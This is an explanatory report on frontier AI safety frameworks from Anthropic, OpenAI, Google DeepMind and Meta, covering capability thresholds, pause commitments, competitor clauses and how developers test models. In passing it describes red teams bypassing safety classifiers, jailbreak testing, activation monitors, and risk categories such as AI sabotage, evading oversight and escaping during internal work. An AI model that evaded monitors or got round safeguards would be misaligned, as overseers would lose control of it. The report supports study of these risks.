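# Frontier AI governance frameworks in practice: evaluation, access control, monitoring and release decisions

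## What a frontier governance framework is and where it came from

A frontier governance framework is a published document in which an AI developer links the risks it measures in a model to the safeguards it will apply and to its decisions on developing and releasing that model. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

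Most frameworks cover only a narrow range of very severe harms. Anthropic's first policy (2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a statute on large AI developers, sets a much lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Companies mostly address bias, privacy and everyday misinformation in other policies, though Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful discrimination in their frameworks.

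### Developers, models and releases

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of company pledges, define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Lawmakers have instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. California counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data), and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Computation is a convenient proxy for capability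 because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it does not measure what the model can do. A fixed threshold can also become outdated, so California requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power and medicine. Nuclear analysts study a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core, and drug regulators measure effects on health indicators chosen in advance. With AI, the worry is about systems nobody has built yet, so there are no past incidents to count. Developers also cannot simply leave out the dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) notes that in biology, the ability to help with a weapon seems likely to arrive together with the ability to help with medical research.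 Developers therefore test each model separately.

Abilities in different fields also grow at different rates, so OpenAI (2023) scored each model separately for cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It planned to repeat the tests during training whenever effective computing power (adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy went a little further and counted what a model could do after extra tuning that cost less than 1% as much as its training, since someone who stole the model or an inventive customer could add that much cheaply.

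A developer can deploy a finished model in several ways. It can let its own staff use the model, often before any public release, which is called internal deployment. It can offer a limited preview to a few chosen outsiders. It can sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and cut off customers. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the model. Anyone can then copy this open-weight model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

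The same model therefore carries a different risk under each arrangement. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this into a formula:

E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

Here E[H] is the expected extra harm per year from a model on a public interface, and s_r is a multiplier for release condition r. The multiplier is 1 for a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights. With an invented multiplier of 0.1 for vetted customers, a model that would add $1 billion of expected harm on a public interface would add $100 million if only those customers could use it. Nobody has good measurements of these multipliers. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative and rate the evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their model.

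The formula doesn't fit internal use well, because some of the danger comes from simply having the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated the risks of actively using a model from the risks of possessing it, such as someone stealing the weights or the model escaping during internal work. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing before release does not adequately manage the risk. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties and covers internal use in separate provisions.

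### The chain from threat to decision

The frameworks have different titles but share a design. Karnofsky and others call its core an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the developer must have certain protections in place. The developer describes a threat, sets a threshold, tests the model, matches safeguards to the results, decides how to proceed and then monitors what happens afterwards.

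The threat is a plausible route from a model to severe harm. METR found that the three most common routes across the twelve frameworks were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The developer uses the route to derive a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a fresh decision. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explain in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind's researchers trace the paths to harm in a field and then look for the minimum ability a model would need to play a part.

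Developers then use quick tests as stand-ins for the real danger and decide in advance which score will count as a warning. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (a title Microsoft also uses) that a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes acted as though the model had. Third-party evaluators, which are public or private organisations outside the developer, do some of the testing or review the developer's safety claims. An embedded evaluator has staff working inside the developer with access to internal systems. The evaluator's contract may give the developer a redaction right, which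 lets it remove information from the evaluator's report before publication.

Safeguards are any measures that lower the risk from the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They add classifiers, which are smaller models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block those in a forbidden category. They protect the weights against theft. They also use tiered access, which gives users different models or levels of safeguard depending on who the users are and what they need.

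The developer then has to decide whether to proceed. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company advises the leadership and the board. Such a group may review a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given activity is safe enough to go ahead. Developers usually publish a system card with a model, giving test results and the risk findings they drew from them. Some also issue a risk report, a periodic assessment of the risks from all their models together. After release, the developer monitors use. Escalation is the path by which an alert, a test result or an employee's concern reaches someone with authority to act.

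In a hypothetical case, a company is training a model called Alder and has set a threshold at meaningful help to novices who want to make a known biological weapon. Partway through training, Alder exceeds the warning score on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The company then runs a slower test in which volunteers with some undergraduate biology attempt harmless planning tasks, half using Alder and half using only a search engine. The Alder group does better, but the sample is too small to show with confidence whether the model has reached the threshold, so the company treats the threshold as met. Its engineers train Alder to refuse such requests, put a classifier in front of it and move the weights to more closely guarded servers. An outside team attacks the classifier and bypasses it on the ninth day. The engineers fix the flaw, and the team's next attempt fails. Safety staff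 write the safety case, the advisory group recommends offering Alder through a paid interface but not releasing its weights openly, and the chief executive agrees. If the second attack had also succeeded, the framework would have required the company to hold Alder back, perhaps even from its own staff. Three months after launch, the advisory group receives an alert about a cluster of accounts and must reconsider whether the safety case is still valid.

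Frameworks differ in which elements they contain. All twelve in METR's comparison describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds. The most demanding commitment is to stop, and nine frameworks state conditions for halting deployment while eight state conditions for halting development.

### From company promise to legal duty

The idea of a frontier governance framework took shape at ARC Evals, a testing group that renamed itself METR in December 2023. Anthropic consulted the group and adopted the first company policy, effective 19 September 2023. The policy borrowed graded safety levels from the rules for handling dangerous microbes and committed Anthropic to pause or delay whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. It defined the levels for current models and the next level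 up but left the higher ones for later, which Anthropic compared to building an aeroplane in flight.

A week later, METR made the general case for conditional pauses. It argued that they could satisfy both people who wanted a moratorium on AI and people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. Because careful companies might halt while careless ones continued, METR suggested an exception. A developer could continue if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other means of preventing it, and told its employees, its board and the state that its work was no longer safe. The post also warned that voluntary commitments would probably not contain the risks.

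OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its framework, which graded models from low to critical risk. OpenAI could release a model to customers only if it was graded medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it was graded high or below. Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024. At the time, Dragan and colleagues described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models.

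Four days later, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies' own thresholds still differed substantially in July 2026, when Anterola and colleagues described them as ad hoc and hard for outsiders to check.

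Four more companies later joined the Seoul signatories. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia had joined the first three companies to publish one. Six signatories had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor promised one.

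People disagreed early on about what the documents were worth. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called them "pauses done right", while the critics summarised in *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* saw them as promises of later action that took pressure off regulators. Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the wording of its 2023 post, granted that the commitments were often vague and thinly justified. He defended them as early versions, to be tried and revised the way software companies revise products, because mature risk management could take decades. That defence is strong as long as revision makes the commitments better, but it also leaves a company free to loosen a promise just when the promise starts to constrain it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objected that food and drug makers lost the right to be sole judges of their own safety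 long ago.

Under a purely voluntary framework, the developer writes its own commitments, judges whether it has kept them and can change them at will. Legislators began to limit this discretion in 2025. California's statute, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must also give reasons for any material change and may not make materially false statements about their compliance, but they still choose the thresholds. OpenAI now keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* meets the legal baseline in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including anything beyond what the law requires. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

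### Changing decisions or documenting them

A company may be legally required to have a framework and follow it, but the framework may still not change what the company does. It might only document a choice the company would have made anyway. From outside, the two cases can look identical because both produce test results, a system card and a launch. Telling them apart requires examples where a finding led the developer to postpone a launch, release a model to fewer customers or keep it in-house. It also matters whether the developer left a threshold unchanged once a model reached it, and whether an outsider who read the framework beforehand could have predicted the decision.

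*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found their commitments too vague to predict company decisions or to establish whether a company had met them. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. However, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Those findings affected how the models were released, but it is harder to show that a framework has determined whether, when or to whom a model was released.

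## What the frameworks commit developers to

A framework can change a release only if it requires the developer to do something it could otherwise skip. Current frameworks contain few such requirements for their length. Most of the firm requirements are to add safeguards before a release or to publish an assessment. The few promises to halt training depend on conditions that the developer itself judges.

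Developers revise these documents often, so the version matters. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of what it used to call its Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI substantially revised the Preparedness Framework, one of its two texts, in April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025.

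| Developer and text | Risk domains | Named thresholds | What crossing one requires | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | One each for known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | Current safeguards or better for weapons; risk reporting for sabotage; named security, logging and testing projects for automated research | Release and internal use; delay to training only in certain competitive situations |
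| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Tiers 1 to 3 (none yet for manipulation) | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Release; some internal use, where a model might evade oversight |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High, critical | Sufficient safeguards | Release at high; development as well at critical |
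| Google DeepMind, third version | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Critical capability levels | Review of a safety case | External release; also large-scale internal use for AI research |
| Meta, version 2 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Moderate or lower, high, critical | Safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate | Release at high; further development as well at critical |

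Amazon and Microsoft published similar frameworks in February 2025, covering weapons, cyberattacks and AI that does research or acts on its own. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. xAI's August 2025 framework was unusual in using test scores as limits. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted biological and chemical information, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

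### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set similar thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's second tier begins when a model can meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers a similar person, with perhaps an undergraduate science degree, and Meta's covers small groups with low or moderate skill. All three companies also have a higher level for new weapons. Under Anthropic's May 2026 revision, a model reaches that level if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

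Judging how much a model helps someone requires a baseline, and the companies have mostly chosen baselines from the past. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Meta's cyber scenarios compare costs with a world that has no frontier AI. If a company instead compared its new model with last month's rival models, it would nearly always find a small difference, and its models would rarely if ever cross the threshold. Meta's framework partly allows this kind of comparison, because it treats a model as critical only if deploying it would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta could arguably keep a model out of that category by pointing to a rival's model with the same ability.

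Coverage differs more outside biology. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, while OpenAI and Meta both treat them as a main category. OpenAI reserves its top cyber tier for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing beforehand. On loss of control, Meta asks whether its staff could still judge a model's safety before deployment and monitor the model in operation, rather than trying to list the possible catastrophes. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

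Meta gives the most numbers. For cybersecurity, it starts with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system or solve a puzzle to retrieve a hidden string of text. If the model can solve at least 75% of the exercises in any category, given ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and holds the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. The rating stands if, for example, the model then compromises a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms. An outsider with access to the model and the exercises could check whether Meta had followed this rule. Few other provisions in the frameworks are as easy to check, because most depend on whether help is "significant" or risk is "acceptable".

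### From stopping to considering

Few of these duties apply to training. Once a model meets the critical threshold in Meta's framework, Meta may continue developing it only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The framework's first version, from February 2025, required Meta to stop development at this point, whereas version 2 labels the same table row "Develop with Mitigations". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise calls for safeguards during development at the critical level. The explicit ban in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers deployment. OpenAI may approve further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not specify what happens to training if the risk is too high.

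A duty to add safeguards before release is much more common, though how much it demands depends on the threshold a model must meet. Meta must reduce a model's risk from high to moderate before deploying it, and gives an example of the evidence it would accept in biology. The model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack and still meet the example standard. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models or riskier deployments.

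For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) package, which includes classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards, and security controls. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong across more kinds of use, plus policy proposals for governments. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry at the novel-weapons threshold, but does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. This would probably require security near SL4, the second-highest grade on a scale from the research institute RAND.

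Publication duties are firmer because it is clear whether a report has been published. Anthropic must issue a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, it must also disclose every redaction in the public version, at least in general terms. The amendment narrowed access inside the company by requiring Anthropic to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

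Meta will publish a preparedness report for each open or closed release of a frontier model. Its reports on internal use go only to "relevant authorities", and only "as appropriate". OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month or if the old model's abilities have not materially changed. Both companies control the analysis in their reports. Publication gives outsiders something to criticise, but a company can fulfil the duty to publish even if its report says the model is dangerous.

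The weakest provisions commit a company only to try or consider something. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. Meta will consider giving defenders early access to a model with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic's policy requires it to maintain a list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as "public goals" and "not hard commitments". The company will strive not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to meet it.

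Such a goal can still lead a developer to do the work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months before its deadline. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident that it could do so. The company itself chose the goal, defined success and assessed the result.

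### Clauses that give way

Every framework gives its developer some way to avoid its commitments, and the simplest is to leave decisions to the developer's judgement. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a threshold has been reached, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, its rule for less dangerous high-risk models has no such qualification. Companies can also rewrite the documents. OpenAI gives itself 30 days after a material update to the Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and its reasons, while Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

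Other clauses depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

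Anthropic's version is the most elaborate, and it requires the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Roughly, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

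If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and needed a year to make its model safe, the delay would use up its lead, and the duty to wait would lapse before the work was done.

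The other duty applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or nearly has a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does. If a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not commit to delaying.

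Neither duty to delay applies in the case people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The duties also don't apply to a model that could help design novel biological weapons but falls short of the research threshold. When the facts about competitors are unclear, which Anthropic expects to be common, the company uses its best judgement.

Going ahead in such a race does bring other duties. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own are creating high risk across the industry, and justifies proceeding partly by arguing that its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and report its efforts to encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit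 Trust must both approve the risk report. These steps make it harder to go ahead quietly, but they do not require the model to be safe.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whether the company had to pause depended on its own safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 (May 2025), the last before the rewrite, allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model if its abilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company needed to have the required safeguards in place and to have checked that it did not need stronger ones.

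A footnote to that pledge already made an exception, letting Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the concern behind that footnote the basis of the whole policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others kept training and deploying models with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research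 and influence the field, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The company also judged that the old policy had only partly worked. It had hoped that other companies would follow its example and that the law would then do the same. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz from April 2026, summarises the company's own assessment. Anthropic had built stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks, and the idea had entered state law. But people still disagreed about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and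 governments had moved slowly.

Mowshowitz's main objection concerns trust. He credits Anthropic with admitting openly that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them when making important decisions. He says breaking them made later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments, because others had little reason to make such a pledge if the company best known for it could not keep it. In a follow-up post, he calls version 3 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic assesses the "strong arguments" behind it and can change the plan at any time. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic failed to meet the standards it recommends to everyone, voluntary self-governance would largely have failed.

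Holden Karnofsky, who had defended early frameworks in 2024 as drafts to revise, took the other side. By then at Anthropic, he advocated the rewrite and argued that the earlier strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake. Later in 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints against the company included the abandoned pledge and a separate compliance framework. He considered that framework weaker than the policy, and it placed no binding limits on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for California's statute, aggressive filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model.

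Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but it doesn't address the complaint about the text. The collective action argument is a good reason for an exception when a reckless competitor is close behind, but a weaker reason to remove the general duty before one has appeared, especially when the old policy already had an exception for that case. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and tightened the footnote's conditions, using METR's 2023 proposal, with its narrow exception for dangerous rivals, as a model.

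Some reports overstated the change, though. The Indian Express wrote that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy removed most of Anthropic's obligation to pause, but it does not commit the company to continuing development. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate.

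### What grades can measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study in which most frameworks scored poorly, grades the texts in the most detail. Its 65 criteria are drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. The frameworks most often fell short on setting numerical limits on tolerable risk, stating the capabilities at which a company would pause development, and looking systematically for unknown risks. Anthropic's rewrite, which came after the study, moved further from fixed pause conditions but added regular company-wide risk reports.

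A framework scored on its text gets credit for precise promises whether or not the company can keep them. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin in its tests, so that the company would notice danger before its models' effective computing power had grown sixfold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It also found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, that it had replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

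Anthropic then loosened the rules in the second version of its policy, which doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. A grader looking for exact commitments would have preferred the first version, although Anthropic had not fully met it. The current version calls for an outside review about once a year, which could catch such lapses. The reviewer will check only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

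A framework's text can also understate what a company will do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, but called a pause in AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable". Nine months after giving up most of its duty to pause, Anthropic had chosen to hold back releases, which no one could have predicted by scoring its written commitments.

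## How developers test a model and decide whether a threshold is met

A framework's strongest duties begin only when the developer decides that a model has reached a threshold, and the developer bases that decision mostly on its own tests. Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe this process in enough detail to follow each step. The cards cover Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in June, in July and on 1 September respectively. Anthropic limits the Mythos models to vetted users and offers the same models to everyone else under the name Fable, with stronger safeguards.

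### Preparing the model

A model changes throughout training, so testers must first choose which version to test. Developers save copies, called snapshots or checkpoints, as training proceeds. Anthropic tests several of these and bases its finding on the version it plans to release and on the trend leading up to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports the highest score any snapshot reached on each biology test, as an estimate of the most the model could do.

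Anthropic trains the release version of a model to refuse harmful requests, so testing only that version would understate the danger. A model that declines a question about pathogens scores zero whether or not it knows the answer. Testers also use a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. This version often comes from an earlier point in training. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only Mythos 5 with the finished model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Even the helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks.

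Published reports don't always make clear which version of a model produced a result. Anthropic wrote in the summary of findings in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it had run all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but its account of the methods shows that several scores, and most of the work with human testers, came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation, by giving it tools, computing power and time, and pushing it to persist. ExploitBench, for example, measures how many of 16 steps a model completes toward turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 steps when it could stop at any point, and 10.14 when the testing software told it to keep going each time it stopped early.

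### Tests with and without people

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat. Anthropic uses three for known biological weapons. The first is a pair of long tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen. The second, the Virology Capabilities Test, is a set of questions with images. In the third, the model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders.

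To test whether a model could help develop novel weapons, Anthropic uses harmless substitute tasks built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unidentified experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score higher. The sequences are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic calls success on this task a "necessary but insufficient" sign that a model could design novel biological sequences.

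In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and use the model to help plan a catastrophic scenario. They then rate how much the model helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). They also rate whether the plan would work, from 0 to 3.

An uplift trial adds a comparison group that works without the model. For Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but one unusually strong or weak chemist in such a small comparison group could change the result. The company may skip such trials when a model does not advance the frontier, and it ran no tests with human participants on Opus 5's biological or chemical abilities.

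The developer also tests the safeguards it will put around the model. On Opus 5, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained these cyber classifiers partly on attacks generated by its automated red-teaming systems, and outside testers also attacked the safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way to bypass the safeguards.

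Anthropic's specialists then write up the evidence, and colleagues comment on it. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision, and the company publishes a system card when it releases the model. If Anthropic already has the safeguards that a threshold requires, it may focus less on whether the model has crossed that threshold.

### What a run of failures can rule out

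When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Ruling out the ability takes much stronger evidence than a failed test provides, partly for statistical reasons.

Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so many failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

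(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Anthropic gives each model eight attempts at the RNA task, which is enough to show what a model can usually do but not to rule out an occasional success. Even a 3% success rate is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, because 100 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

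The formula also accounts only for bad luck in the trials. It assumes that the testers used the model as well as an attacker would. If a better prompt or a longer time limit would have raised the success rate, repeating the weaker test a thousand times would not reveal that. To rule out a capability, a developer therefore also needs to argue that it elicited the model's abilities well and that the test was no harder than the real task.

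### Known weapons: a threshold treated as met

Anthropic has been unable to make that argument for known weapons since 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic released the model with them. CB-1 is the current policy's name for the threshold for helping novices with known weapons.

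Mythos 5.1's automated scores give some support for the designation. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did poorly on the DNA task, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold and treated the threshold as crossed.

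These scores are less precise than they look. When Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful. It also plans to drop the DNA task because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities largely because it is generally more capable than earlier models that the company had treated the same way as a precaution. Anthropic used the same reasoning for Opus 5. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means the company has not shown that a novice with one of these models could make a weapon.

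### The wet-lab trial

The best public evidence on what novices can do comes from outside the companies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had to figure out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was a type used to deliver gene therapy.

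One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

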